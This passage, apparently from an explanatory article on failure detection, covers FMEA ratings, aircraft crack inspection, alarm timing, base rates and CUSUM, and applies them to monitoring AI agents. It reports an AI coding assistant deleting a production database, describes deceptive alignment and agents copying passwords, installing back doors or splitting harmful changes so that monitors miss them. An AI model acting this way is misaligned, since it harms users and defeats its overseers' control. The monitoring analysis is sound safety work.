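To calculate the coverage, an engineer lists the switch's failure modes, much as in an FMEA, but with failure rates instead of ranks. Broken wires might account for 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ failures an hour, faulty electronics for 0.7 × 10⁻⁶ and a stuck float for 0.2 × 10⁻⁶. A diagnostic current reveals the first two but not the third, so the coverage is 1.8/2.0, or 90 percent. Stuck floats account for all the remaining risk. If more residue than expected makes the float stick twice as often, the total rate of dangerous failures rises by only 10 percent, but the probability of failure on demand doubles.

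The formula simplifies in several other ways:

- It treats repairs as instantaneous, or assumes that the pump stays off until they are complete. If the depot keeps pumping during repairs that take a week, the failures found by self-diagnosis add about 0.0003 to the 0.00088.
- It assumes that the yearly test finds every hidden failure. Suppose that the switch without self-diagnosis has a test that finds only 80 percent of them, and that the rest persist until the depot replaces the switch after ten years. The average then rises from 0.0088 to about 0.025.
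- It describes a single switch whose failures are random and occur at a constant rate. It excludes design mistakes, such as a switch mounted too high in the tank, and any cause that disables the gauge and the switch together.

Detectors can also have hidden failures, which limit the coverage an analyst can claim, according to Wikipedia's article *Failure mode and effects analysis*. If the self-diagnosis were not working 5 percent of the time, its effective coverage would be roughly 85.5 percent, and the probability of failure on demand would be about 0.0013.

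The credit is much smaller if the switch only sounds an alarm and a person has to stop the pump. In the process industries, analysts usually allow at most a tenfold reduction in risk for a person answering an alarm, which assumes that one response in ten will fail. Even this requires a clear alarm, a trained person and enough time. Improving the switch therefore makes little difference. If the switch misses 0.88 percent of demands and the person fails in 10 percent of the remaining cases, the overall chance of failure is 10.8 percent. Adding self-diagnosis to the switch lowers this only to 10.1 percent, a much smaller improvement than connecting the switch directly to the pump would bring.

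### FMEA for AI systems

An AI model has no mechanical part that fails at a known rate. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that FMEA is unsuitable for AI-based systems because it was developed for random failures of hardware parts, whereas software failures come from design. Harm can also emerge from the system as a whole when no single part has failed. Khlaaf recommends analyzing the hazards of the whole system within a clearly defined range of uses.

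This objection is strong against putting a failure rate on a model but weaker against using the worksheet. Manufacturers have long used FMEA for processes, where causes of failure include wrong settings and poor workmanship as well as worn parts. Khlaaf's proposal also needs estimates of likelihood. One example classes biased output from a language model as "occasional", with a probability between one in 1,000 and one in ten, and someone has to justify that range too.

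*Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the process of developing a machine-learning model. It divides the process into eleven steps, from requesting data to analyzing feedback, and lists possible failures and remedies for each. For instance, if data collection takes too long, a self-driving truck may learn from images of the wrong season, so the remedy is to specify the season in the data request. Many of these failures are ordinary mistakes that a developer can check for, such as missing records or sensors whose clocks are out of sync. This makes it feasible in principle to rate failures for severity, occurrence and detection. However, a follow-up paper, *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), introduced new criteria for all three ratings because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous when applied to machine learning.

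Failures in a finished system are often hard to detect because nothing visibly breaks. Ranjith (2026) notes that AI failures in medical devices are often silent, as when a model is confident in a wrong prediction. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, list signals that might reveal failures. For example, missing citations may indicate that a model has invented a fact, and an attempt to use a password outside the assigned task may indicate an unsafe action. Their table pairs each failure with signals and controls but contains no numerical ratings. They explain that occurrence is also hard to rate because public reports describe incidents without recording how much the systems were used, so nobody can turn the counts into rates.

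Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, removed detection from the formula. Their risk score combines severity, probability and exposure (how widely and for how long a failure has effects). This suits their purpose, which is to rank failures that a monitor has already found. But such a score does not cover failures that the monitor misses, and their experiment shows there can be many.

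One experiment used fictional audit files for 120 companies, with a single error, such as a wrong total or a mismatched supplier, planted in a copy of the files for 100 of them. An AI system processed the clean and altered files while monitors examined records of its work. The monitors produced 10,453 findings, but the pattern of findings was the same with and without the planted errors. The system was treating every document as an invoice, and this defect masked everything else. Without testing these monitors, a team could easily have given them a good detection rating for wrong totals. The experiment supports a rating close to 10, the worst score, at least until someone repairs the system. It did not test the full risk score, because the findings were sorted by severity alone.

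### Rating a failure nobody has observed

A detection rating is a rough estimate of the probability that a control will reveal a failure in time, given that the failure occurs. This probability cannot be estimated from data on how often the failure occurs, or from a long record without alarms, because there would be no alarms if the system were healthy or if the monitor missed every failure. To estimate it, someone has to observe how the monitor responds to the failure.

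The failure can also be deliberate. If no wire has ever broken at the depot, a technician can disconnect one and see whether the pump stops. Boston and colleagues did much the same by planting errors. If a monitor catches every planted failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its miss rate. With no trials, the formula that gave 11/12 after ten successes in ten attempts gives one half, which reflects only the observer's initial ignorance.

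Planted failures are informative only if they resemble the real ones. That resemblance is easy to defend for a wire, since a cut wire and a corroded one both interrupt the current. It is harder to defend when nobody knows what the real failure would look like. Younus and colleagues report that FMEA becomes speculative for new technologies with no failure history, because the team has to guess the failure modes and their causes as well as the ratings.

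In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) sketch an analysis of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. They rate its severity as catastrophic, its occurrence as "low but non-zero" and the chance of detecting it as extremely low, because the deception is by definition not obvious. They conclude that the extreme score justifies a large investment in further analysis and mitigation.

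On the usual scales, severity and detection would both be rated 10, so the RPN would be 100 times the occurrence rating. Raising the occurrence rating from 1 to 3 would raise the RPN from 100 to 300 and, under the 2019 handbook, move the failure from low priority to high. The result therefore depends on the occurrence rating, which has the least evidence behind it, and Touzet and colleagues emphasize the lack of historical data on AI failures.

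The detection rating in this example is also a different kind of judgment from the 2 that the depot gave its switch, because it follows from the definition of the failure, without reference to any particular monitor. A definition can establish that the system's ordinary behavior will not reveal the failure, but not what a specific test or monitoring program would find. A 10 is reasonable as a cautious starting assumption, because it gives no credit for detection that nobody has demonstrated. A 3 for the same failure would need evidence from a named monitor tested on a set of planted cases, and an argument that a real case would look similar.

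## Whether detection comes in time

Planting failures can show whether a monitor responds to them, but a monitor may respond reliably and still be too late. An alarm prevents harm only if

detection delay + decision time + action time < available time

The detection delay runs from the start of the fault to the alarm. The decision time runs from the alarm to the choice of a response, and the action time runs from that choice until the response takes effect. The available time is how long the fault would take to cause harm if nobody intervened.

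At the depot with the jammed float, the tank overflows 120 minutes into the delivery, and the switch near the rim sounds an alarm after 108. If an operator needs 3 minutes to decide that the alarm is genuine and 5 minutes to reach the pump and stop it, the delivery ends after 116 minutes, with 4 minutes to spare. If the depot installs a pump that works twice as fast, the tank overflows after 60 minutes and the alarm sounds after 54. The switch and the operator perform as well as before, but the operator stops the pump after 62 minutes, when fuel has been spilling for 2 minutes.

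The depot could connect the switch directly to the pump, which would cut the response to a few seconds. It could also compare the gauge with the metered delivery, which would reveal the jammed float after 6 minutes even with the faster pump.

The inequality has to hold for slow responses as well as typical ones. If an operator usually takes 8 minutes to respond but takes 15 one time in ten, the average is under 9 minutes. That is well within the 12 minutes available after the alarm with the original pump, but the tank will overflow one time in ten.

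### Cars, chemical plants and computer networks

Several fields use this inequality under different names. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, calls the available time the fault tolerant time interval. It ends when a hazardous event could occur, such as a car leaving its lane, whether or not anyone is hurt. The system must detect the fault and react to it within this interval.

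For example, a faulty steering motor might start to turn the wheels by itself, and tests might show that the driver can keep the car in its lane only if this lasts less than 100 milliseconds. A monitor checks the motor every 10 milliseconds and cuts its power after three bad readings in a row. In the worst case, the fault begins just after a check, so detection takes 30 milliseconds. If the motor needs another 20 milliseconds to lose its force, the whole response takes 50 milliseconds, half the time allowed. No driver could react that fast, so the monitor has to cut the power automatically.

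Chemical engineers use the term process safety time for the time between a failure and the accident it would cause if nothing intervened. If a reactor would burst 20 minutes after losing its cooling, its process safety time is 20 minutes. A common rule of thumb allows the protective system half of that, or 10 minutes. This has to cover the lag of the temperature sensor, the time the feed valve takes to close, and the time the contents keep heating up after it has closed.

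The security consultant Winn Schwartau applied the same reasoning to computer networks in the book *Time Based Security* (1999). A bank vault only has to resist a burglar's tools for longer than it takes the alarm to sound and the police to arrive. Schwartau wrote this as P > D + R, where P is how long the protection holds, D is the time to detect the attack and R is the time to react. Few network owners know P. If they assume it is zero, the network is exposed for D + R. An intruder who copies 10 megabytes a second for an hour before being stopped copies 36 gigabytes. Unlike a jammed float, an intruder can also adapt to the defenses, using better tools to shorten P or working quietly to lengthen D.

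### How aircraft engineers came to assume that cracks exist

Metal fatigue is the growth of cracks under repeated loads, and years can pass between the first detectable sign and the failure. Aircraft engineers still spent decades trying to prevent dangerous cracks from developing during an aircraft's service life before they made detection central to their approach.

The US Air Force began to take structural fatigue seriously after two B-47 bombers broke up in separate accidents on March 13, 1958. The bombers' designers had considered only the risk of overloading. *Effect of Aircraft Failures on USAF Structural Requirements* (Lincoln, 2000) describes the program that followed. Engineers loaded a test airframe repeatedly in a laboratory and divided the life it reached by a safety factor, usually four, to get the aircraft's "safe life". With a factor of four, a fighter intended for 4,000 flight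 hours had to survive 16,000 hours of testing. The factor allowed for ordinary variation between airframes, but not for an aircraft that left the factory with a serious crack.

The F-111, a swing-wing fighter-bomber, qualified by this method. After several failures and modifications, a test wing structure reached 16,000 simulated hours. The test loads were harsher than those expected in service, so the Air Force credited the aircraft with a safe life of 6,000 hours. On December 22, 1969, an F-111 with about 100 flight hours lost its left wing while pulling up from a rocket-firing pass in Nevada, and both crew members died, according to AFGROW's *Historical Perspective on Structural Integrity in the USAF*, part of an Air Force design handbook.

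A fatigue crack had grown from a flaw in the steel fitting on which the wing pivoted. The flaw was present before the first flight. Lincoln reports that metallurgists thought it was a crack that formed as the forged part cooled, while AFGROW describes it as a forging lap, a fold in the metal.

The Air Force grounded the fleet and tested each aircraft by loading its structure to the design limit at −40 °C. Cold makes this steel more brittle, so a smaller crack can break it. An aircraft that survived could have no crack above a certain size, and engineers could calculate how long a smaller one would take to become dangerous at normal temperatures. By February 1972 the Air Force had tested 340 aircraft, and it repeated the test after about 1,500 flight hours. Over the years, 11 aircraft suffered major failures in these tests. Lincoln concludes that each would have failed in flight before reaching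 the life that the fatigue tests had supposedly validated. These failures are much stronger evidence against the safe-life method than the crash alone, which the Air Force could not reproduce in a laboratory and might otherwise have dismissed as a freak event.

An advisory board recommended a different approach, called damage tolerance, for all future aircraft, and the Air Force adopted it in standards from 1972 and 1974. Engineers assume that a crack exists from the start, calculate how fast it will grow, and schedule inspections to find it before the structure becomes too weak. Lincoln gives the assumed initial crack size for recent aircraft as 1.27 millimeters.

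Civil aviation took longer to adopt safety by inspection. *Fuselage Structural Integrity Forum* (2011), a set of slides from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes a progression from safety by retirement to safety by design and then to safety by inspection. After fatigue destroyed two Comet airliners in 1954, the rules of 1956 allowed "fail-safe" designs, in which a second part carries the load if the first one breaks. The slides note that this approach also relied on damage being obvious. In May 1977 a Boeing 707 of the airline Dan-Air, certified as fail-safe, lost its horizontal stabilizer because of a fatigue crack. The second part can carry the load only for a limited time, so somebody has to find the broken part before the second one fails too. The Air Force had already learned this from the loss of an F-4 fighter in 1973.

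The FAA had begun reviewing its fatigue rules in November 1976, so change was already under discussion when the Dan-Air crash strengthened the case for it. The FAA issued the new rule, Amendment 25-45, in October 1978, and Sassofia (2023), a training company, dates its introduction to December 1. The accompanying guidance, FAA's *Damage-Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (1978), called the detection of damage before it becomes dangerous "the ultimate control". It also recommended materials and stress levels that make cracks grow slowly, and features that stop them from spreading. Designers can therefore give inspectors more time to find damage.

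### Choosing an inspection interval

Inspecting a structure for a crack is useful only after the crack is large enough to find and before it reaches its critical size, at which the structure can no longer carry the required load. The FAA (2023) defines the detectable size as the smallest that an inspector can find reliably and repeatedly. If the detectable size is larger than the critical size, no inspection schedule will reliably catch the crack in time.

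Suppose a crack takes 12,000 flights to grow from detectable to critical, and each inspection finds it with a probability of 90 percent. This is a realistic figure, since Air Force inspection standards use a detection probability of 0.9, demonstrated with 95 percent confidence. If the airline inspects every 4,000 flights, the crack will be present at three inspections. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of missing it, the probability that all three do is

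0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent

| Interval between inspections | Chances to find the crack | Probability of missing it |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 flights | 1 | 10% |
| 6,000 flights | 2 | 1% |
| 4,000 flights | 3 | 0.1% |
| 3,000 flights | 4 | 0.01% |

Inspecting every 4,000 flights instead of every 6,000 requires 50 percent more inspections and cuts the number of missed cracks by a factor of ten. The percentages apply to each crack, so an airline with 500 such cracks across its fleet should expect to miss five with the longer interval and has about a 39 percent chance of missing at least one with the shorter interval. The third inspection can fall anywhere between 8,000 and 12,000 flights after the crack becomes detectable, which may be so late that the airline has to ground the aircraft at once.

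The chance of missing a crack depends heavily on how fast it grows. If harder use makes the crack grow twice as fast, it becomes critical after 6,000 flights. With inspections every 4,000 flights, half of such cracks are inspected twice before then and half only once. The probability of a miss is then the average of 1 and 10 percent, or 5.5 percent, which is 55 times the original figure. Something similar happened with the Air Force's T-38 trainer. According to Lincoln, the training command changed how it flew the aircraft without telling the maintenance engineers, who therefore kept the old inspection intervals, and an aircraft failed. AFGROW's *Required Periods Of Safe Damage Growth* explains that the Air Force handbook allows for such uncertainty by requiring a damaged structure to last longer than the planned inspection interval.

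### Cracks that every inspection misses

The multiplication also assumes that a crack missed once is no harder to find the next time. Suppose instead that one crack in 100 lies at an angle that the equipment can't detect, and that inspectors find each of the others with a probability of 90.9 percent. A single inspection still finds 90 percent of all cracks, so a test of the equipment would give the same result as before. But the probability of missing a crack three times is now

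0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 0.0107, or about 1.1 percent

This is roughly eleven times the earlier figure. A fourth inspection lowers it only to about 1.0 percent, and further inspections cannot bring it below 1 percent because they cannot find the hidden cracks.

The F-111 fitting had passed three kinds of inspection at the factory. In the magnetic test, iron particles should have gathered at the flaw, but the part's size and unusual shape left the magnetic field too weak. The ultrasonic test could not detect a flaw at that angle to the surface. The X-rays probably missed the crack because of its tightness and orientation. If each method had independently missed one flaw in ten, all three would have missed only one flaw in a thousand.

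We cannot estimate from one crash how often the methods fail together, because nobody counted the flaws they caught. But the explanations for the missed flaw all involve lasting properties of the part and the flaw, so repeating the same three tests would probably have given the same result. Using different methods did not guarantee that they would fail independently either. The cold test was a better complement because it depended on the part's strength, so even a crack that no instrument could detect could be found when the steel broke.

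Real inspections can also do better than the simple calculation suggests, because cracks usually become easier to find as they grow. So the second and third inspections may be more likely to find a crack than the first. But FAA guidance concludes from service history that directed inspections are never reliable enough to find every crack. Lincoln adds that an inspector is considerably more likely to miss a significant crack than a manufacturer is to deliver an aircraft with an initial flaw larger than the design assumes.

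### When a monitor flags an AI agent

The available time can be much shorter for an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in steps such as running commands and editing files. In July 2025 an AI coding assistant wiped a startup's production database during what should have been routine work. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue that tests of monitors should record when the alarm sounds as well as whether it does.

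The researchers compiled 127 patterns of harmful behavior from security databases, records of AI incidents and their own observations of coding agents. They then had language models write records of agents at work. In the harmful records, the agent departs from its task at a known step, for example by copying passwords or installing a back door. People with a background in security reviewed each record. The collection contains 9,429 records, with an average of about 13 steps. The main comparison used 216 records, half of them harmful, based on patterns not used to develop the monitors.

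Each monitor examined one proposed action at a time, before the agent carried it out. The early intervention rate is

harmful runs first flagged at the harmful step or up to three steps later / all harmful runs flagged

A flag before the harmful step earns no credit, because the agent has not yet done anything wrong. The rate also ignores harmful runs that the monitor never flags. Multiplying it by the share of harmful runs flagged gives the share of all harmful runs that the monitor catches early, shown in the last column:

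| Monitor | Harmful runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Early intervention rate | Harmful runs caught early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that judges each step | 95% | 6% | 0.89 | 85% |
| 847 text patterns | 86% | 78% | 0.23 | 20% |
| Text patterns, with unclear cases sent to the language model | 76% | 44% | 0.40 | 30% |
| 23 categories of forbidden behavior | 24% | 25% | 0.08 | 2% |

The language model and the text patterns flagged similar shares of the harmful runs, but their early intervention rates differed almost fourfold. A monitor that flagged every run at a random step would score 0.24, slightly more than the text patterns did.

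The text patterns raised their first alarm an average of five steps before the harmful step, usually in response to innocent code. A developer who stopped every run at the first alarm would have prevented the harm in those cases, but would also have stopped 78 percent of the clean runs. The fourfold gap therefore reflects how well each monitor recognizes a harmful step more than how quickly it raises an alarm.

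A flag within three steps may also be too late. An agent gathering files to send elsewhere may need several steps, but one command can delete a database. The language model scored 1.00 on destructive actions, but there were only about 18 such runs, and a flag raised two steps after a deletion would have counted as early. Felicia and colleagues found lower rates when agents gave themselves extra permissions (0.72) or leaked data (0.78). The language model's median delay was zero steps, so most of its flags came before the harmful action took effect. Real runs may be harder to judge, because these records were tidier than those of working systems and each had a definite turning point.

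The monitor's alarm must also lead to a response. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analyzed a generic AI company whose agents write code for its internal systems. They reconstructed its safeguards from public documents, so they could identify ways oversight could fail but not how often it does. One hazard they list is an agent that works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene. They require oversight to be faster than the agent for every action that affects safety. If it is not, the company must notice the gap and either slow the agent down or hold back its output until the overseers catch up.

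In one scenario, people review suspicious sessions about 30 minutes after they end. An agent that acts every 10 seconds would take 180 further actions in that time, and its code may already be in the company's shared software before the monitor's result arrives. A shutdown can also come too late even when the safety team recognizes the danger promptly, because the team has to wait for approval, and a faster monitor would not shorten that wait.

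An agent working faster than its overseers is a useful warning sign, but how soon it could cause harm matters more. A slow agent can still delete a database with its first command, while a fast one that only drafts documents may not need rapid oversight.

### Ways to gain time

The most direct way to lengthen the available time is to slow the process down. Halving the flow of fuel would give the depot's operator 24 minutes after the alarm instead of 12. After the B-47 accidents, the Air Force restricted the bombers' weight, speed and maneuvers while it investigated. Slowing an agent can greatly reduce how much it gets done, though. If reviews take 30 minutes and the company will tolerate no more than 10 unreviewed actions, an agent that acted every 10 seconds can act only once every three minutes, or 18 times slower.

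Developers can also release a new version in stages, which limits the harm done before a fault is detected, although it does not speed up detection. If 1 percent of a million customers receive an update a week before the rest, a fault that appears within days affects at most 10,000 of them. A fault that takes ten days to appear will reach everyone. A rare fault may also reach everyone, because by the rule of three, 10,000 customers without a failure are still compatible with 300 failures among a million.

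*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar restriction in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The example is a fictional robot manufacturer that uses an AI agent to write product code. Whenever the agent changes, it may only propose code until the company has retested the agent.

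Another option is to make actions reversible. If the system keeps a deleted database for 30 days, staff have that long to restore it, although customers may be unable to use the service in the meantime. This protection fails if the agent can also delete the stored copy. Carlucci and colleagues also warn that dependencies can prevent a safe return to an earlier version, for instance when other programs have come to rely on the change.

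Finally, a blocking monitor can hold an action until the check is finished, so a slow check delays the work but doesn't give the action time to cause harm. Barrett and colleagues use this to answer the objection that shutting down an agent after it has caused harm is too late to prevent that harm. In their setup, none of the agent's code enters the product until it passes review.

Holding every change until a person approves it creates a queue. If a person needs three minutes to check a change, an agent that proposes 60 changes an hour adds 40 to the backlog every hour, and the reviewer will be tempted to approve changes unread. Holding only irreversible actions shortens the queue, but somebody has to identify those actions correctly in advance. Deleting a file, for example, may be harmless or disastrous, depending on whether another copy exists.

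Holding an action also helps only if the check detects the danger. An agent could split a harmful change into several parts that each look innocent. Barrett and colleagues therefore add a review of everything the agent has contributed. This review may find the problem only after the code has passed the gate, so they require a quarantine that removes all the agent's work since the last verified version. The safety case is a design for these controls, but most of the evidence that they would work has yet to be gathered.

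### When fault and harm coincide

Some failures cause harm too quickly for anyone to intervene. If an agent posts a password on a public website, the password is exposed immediately, and deleting the post won't reliably undo the leak. An alarm may still prompt the owner to change the password, which limits further harm. Slowing the agent would not have helped, because a single action leaked the password. A blocking monitor could have stopped the post if it had recognized the password, but it could not prevent an injury that occurs the moment an electronic part fails without warning.

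A fault may also exist for years and stay hidden until it causes harm. Barrett and colleagues point out that suspending a coding agent does not fix defective code in robots that customers already own. The manufacturer can audit and recall them, but if the audit misses the defect, the first sign may be an injury. The safety case therefore also relies on physical limits on the robots' movements that no software can override.

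The aircraft rules make an exception for structures where detection cannot be made to work. The FAA's 1978 guidance named landing gear and engine mounts as typical examples, and the European rule, EASA's *CS 25.571 Damage tolerance and fatigue evaluation of structure*, has an exception for structures where damage tolerance is impractical. Manufacturers make landing gear from very strong steel, in which a crack may be critical while still almost too small to find. They may therefore use the safe-life method, replacing such parts after a fixed period whether or not anyone has found a crack.

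Old airframes pose a similar problem, because many small cracks can develop at the same time. Lincoln reports that cracks of about one millimeter can remove a fail-safe structure's protection, and inspectors struggle to find cracks that small. FAA's *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011) therefore does not allow manufacturers to rely on inspections alone against such widespread damage. They must show that it is unlikely to occur before the aircraft reaches a set limit on its operational life, with parts replaced or modified if necessary.

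The Air Force faced this decision with its KC-135 tankers. One analysis predicted one to fourteen losses by the time the fleet reached 13,000 flight hours, and later examinations of dismantled wings found more damage than the analysis had assumed. Engineers recommended replacing the lower wing surfaces at 8,000 to 9,000 hours, and the Air Force completed the work without losing an aircraft.

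## Rare failures, false alarms and where to set the threshold

A monitor can usually give earlier warning if it raises the alarm on weaker evidence, but it will also raise more false alarms. The right evidence threshold depends on how rare the fault is and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### Hit rate and false alarm rate

The hit rate is the share of real faults that trigger an alarm from the monitor. The false alarm rate is the share of healthy cases that trigger one, which differs from the share of alarms that are false.

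Suppose the depot compares the measured level in its tank with the predicted level, and that measurement errors make the shortfall vary around zero with a standard deviation of 2 centimeters. A leak of half a cubic meter an hour adds 6 centimeters after 12 hours. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the two rates depend on the alarm threshold as follows:

| Alarm threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
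|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 98% | 16% |
| 4 cm | 84% | 2.3% |
| 6 cm | 50% | 0.13% |

Moving the threshold always improves one rate and worsens the other. UT Austin's computer security lecture notes, *Intrusion Detection*, point out that it is easy to build a detector that never misses an attack or one that never raises a false alarm. The first can raise an alarm every time, and the second can stay silent. To improve both rates at once, the depot needs better measurements. If it halved the scatter to 1 centimeter, a threshold of 3 centimeters would give a hit rate of 99.9 percent and a false alarm rate of 0.13 percent.

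### When nearly every alarm is false

Suppose an AI agent takes a million actions, of which 10 are harmful, and that a monitor has a hit rate of 99 percent and a false alarm rate of 1 percent. We can expect these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions (10) | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Harmless actions (999,990) | 9,999.9 | 989,990.1 |

The monitor raises about 10,010 alarms, but only about 10 of them, or one in a thousand, are real, because it also flags 1 percent of about a million harmless actions. Catching every harmful action would barely change this proportion. Cutting the false alarm rate to one in 100,000 would leave about 10 false alarms, so about half of all alarms would be real.

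Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about programs that look for intruders in computer systems. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the accuracy of the test and ignore how rare real intrusions are. Axelsson imagined a small installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if the program never missed an intrusion, it would need a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2 percent would be real. The number of intrusions was a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. With ten times as many intrusions and the same false alarm rate of one in 1,000, only about 17 percent of alarms would be real.

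The base rate also depends on whether the monitor classifies single actions or whole sessions. If the agent's million actions are split into 10,000 sessions of 100, and each harmful action falls in a different session, then one session in 1,000 is harmful. A monitor that classified whole sessions with the same two rates would raise only about 110 alarms, 10 of them real. But to achieve those rates, it would have to assess each session as a whole. If it flagged a session whenever any action looked suspicious, with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm per action, it would flag about 63 percent of the harmless sessions.

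### Weighing a false alarm against a loss

A monitor whose alarms are 99.9 percent false can still be worth having. Let p be the probability that a fault is real, given all the evidence so far. Let C be the cost of a false alarm and L the loss that an alarm avoids if the fault is real. On average, raising the alarm saves pL and costs (1 − p)C, so it is worthwhile if pL > (1 − p)C, or

p/(1 − p) > C/L

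The left side is the odds that the fault is real. If it costs $5 for a person to review a flagged action and stopping a harmful one avoids a loss of $10,000, the odds must be better than 1 to 2,000 for review to be worthwhile. In the example they are about 1 to 1,010, so the company should review every alarm. Reviewing the false alarms costs about $50,000, and stopping the harmful actions avoids losses of $99,000. If stopping a harmful action saved only $2,000, the company would spend $50,000 to save about $20,000.

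L is the loss avoided, which may be much smaller than the loss the fault would cause. If an alarm comes too late to stop the harm, L includes only what staff can still save. If reviewers wrongly dismiss half of the real alarms, L falls by half.

An alarm multiplies the odds that an action is harmful by the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate, here 99, and the absence of an alarm divides them by about the same factor. The odds start at about 1 to 100,000, rise to 1 to 1,010 after an alarm and fall to 1 to 9.9 million if there is no alarm. Suppose a harmful action would cause an avoidable loss of $5 million. A $5 review is then worthwhile if the odds of harm are at least 1 to 1 million, so without a monitor every action would be worth reviewing. With the monitor, the company can skip actions that raise no alarm.

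If the avoidable loss is $500 million, the required odds are 1 to 100 million, and even actions the monitor has passed are worth reviewing, so the monitor no longer affects the decision. The company needs a monitor that misses far fewer harmful actions or a much cheaper review, or it has to keep the agent from taking such actions at all. The miss rate therefore matters more for catastrophic losses than in Axelsson's example, where false alarms were the main obstacle.

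The rule also becomes less reliable as the loss grows, because the decision then depends on tiny probabilities. Nobody can tell from experience whether the probability of an unprecedented failure is 1 in 10 million or 1 in 1 billion. Even a huge potential loss doesn't justify acting on every conceivable sign of danger, since the response may also be dangerous. The pilots of the Airbus A300 whose screens went blank during a recovery faced a false alarm with a very high C.

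A sensible approach is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. A weak signal is enough to justify pausing an agent for a minute, because the pause causes little disruption, but shutting down a service that hospitals rely on requires much stronger evidence. A monitor can therefore have several thresholds, with milder responses at the lower ones.

### Adding up weak evidence

A monitor can also combine many signals, each too weak to justify an alarm alone. In the factory control charts that the statistician Walter Shewhart introduced, an alarm depended only on the latest measurement. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) explain in *Quickest Change Detection* that small changes can therefore take a long time to detect. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed keeping a running total instead, a method now called CUSUM (cumulative sum).

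Suppose the depot restarts its prediction from the measured level every morning, and that a leak of 2 cubic meters a day begins. Each day's shortfall is now 2 centimeters on average, but it still varies with a standard deviation of 2 centimeters. A daily limit of 5 centimeters would rarely catch this. With CUSUM, the computer updates a total S once a day:

S = max(0, previous S + shortfall − 1)

The 1 centimeter is an allowance, halfway between the average shortfall of a healthy tank (0) and that of a leaking one (2). The alarm sounds when S reaches 5:

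| Day | Shortfall | Shortfall − 1 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 cm | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −2.1 cm | −3.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.9 cm | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 4 | −0.7 cm | −1.7 | 0.2 |
| 5 (leak begins) | 3.8 cm | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 6 | −0.4 cm | −1.4 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 2.2 cm | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 0.9 cm | −0.1 | 2.7 |
| 9 | 4.6 cm | 3.6 | 6.3 (alarm) |

No single day's shortfall stands out, and the one on day 3, when the tank was healthy, was larger than those on three of the five days with a leak. But S tends to fall by 1 a day while the tank is healthy and to rise by 1 a day once it leaks. Without the floor at zero, a year of healthy days would drive S far below zero, and a new leak would take about a year to bring it back up.

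The threshold again trades false alarms for delay, but on much better terms:

| Threshold for S | Average time between false alarms | Average delay for this leak |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 10 weeks | 5 days |
| 10 cm | 2.6 years | 10 days |
| 15 cm | 32 years | 15 days |

Each extra 5 days of delay makes false alarms roughly 12 to 14 times rarer. A 5-centimeter limit on the daily shortfall would give a false alarm about every 23 weeks and take an average of 15 days to catch the leak. CUSUM with the same rate of false alarms takes about 7 days.

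The general result is that when false alarms are rare,

average delay ≈ ln(γ)/D

where γ is the average time between false alarms and D measures how much evidence of the change one observation provides on average. Statisticians call D the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and for this leak it is 0.5 a day. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, credits Lorden with the first proof, in 1971, that CUSUM comes close to the best possible worst-case delay as false alarms become rare. According to Veeravalli and Banerjee, George Moustakides later proved that it is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion.

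*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the delay intuitively. To keep false alarms γ observations apart, a detector must collect ln(γ) units of evidence before it raises the alarm, and each observation supplies D units. The paper applies this to language models that begin to invent facts partway through an answer, and estimates D at about 3.5 per token (a word or piece of a word). At that rate, even the best detector needs about two tokens if one false alarm per 1,000 tokens is acceptable, and about four if the limit is one per million.

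These results assume that the designer knows what the data look like before and after the change. If the depot leaks only 1 cubic meter a day, the leak cancels the allowance. With a threshold of 10 centimeters, the average delay then grows from 10 days to about 38. An intruder who knows the allowance can try to stay below it.

For AI agents, it matters whether the monitor counts in actions or in seconds. In *Bistable by Construction*, Modgil (2026) replayed 20 recordings of agents fixing software, with different pauses between their actions. One monitor kept a running score of the agent's trouble and raised an alarm whenever the score was above a limit. The score decayed by half roughly every 150 seconds. With pauses of a second or less, it soon passed the limit and stayed there, so the alarm was on almost constantly. With pauses of a minute, it decayed faster than it grew and reached the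 limit in only one recording. A CUSUM rule that subtracted its allowance once per action gave identical alarms at every pause length.

Modgil also tried raising an alarm only when the score crossed the limit, and not raising another until the score had clearly fallen. This reduced the alarms to three or fewer per run. The methods made the alarms fewer or more consistent, but none reproduced the moments at which human reviewers thought someone should intervene.

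### What too many alarms do to people

Reviewing the 10,010 alarms in the earlier example would take about 500 hours at three minutes each. The cost rule can justify that work, but it treats every review as equally careful. Axelsson cites research on operators of power stations, paper mills and other plants, which suggests that most people lose faith in an alarm system well before half of its alarms are false. When Axelsson wrote, nobody had run such experiments in computer security.

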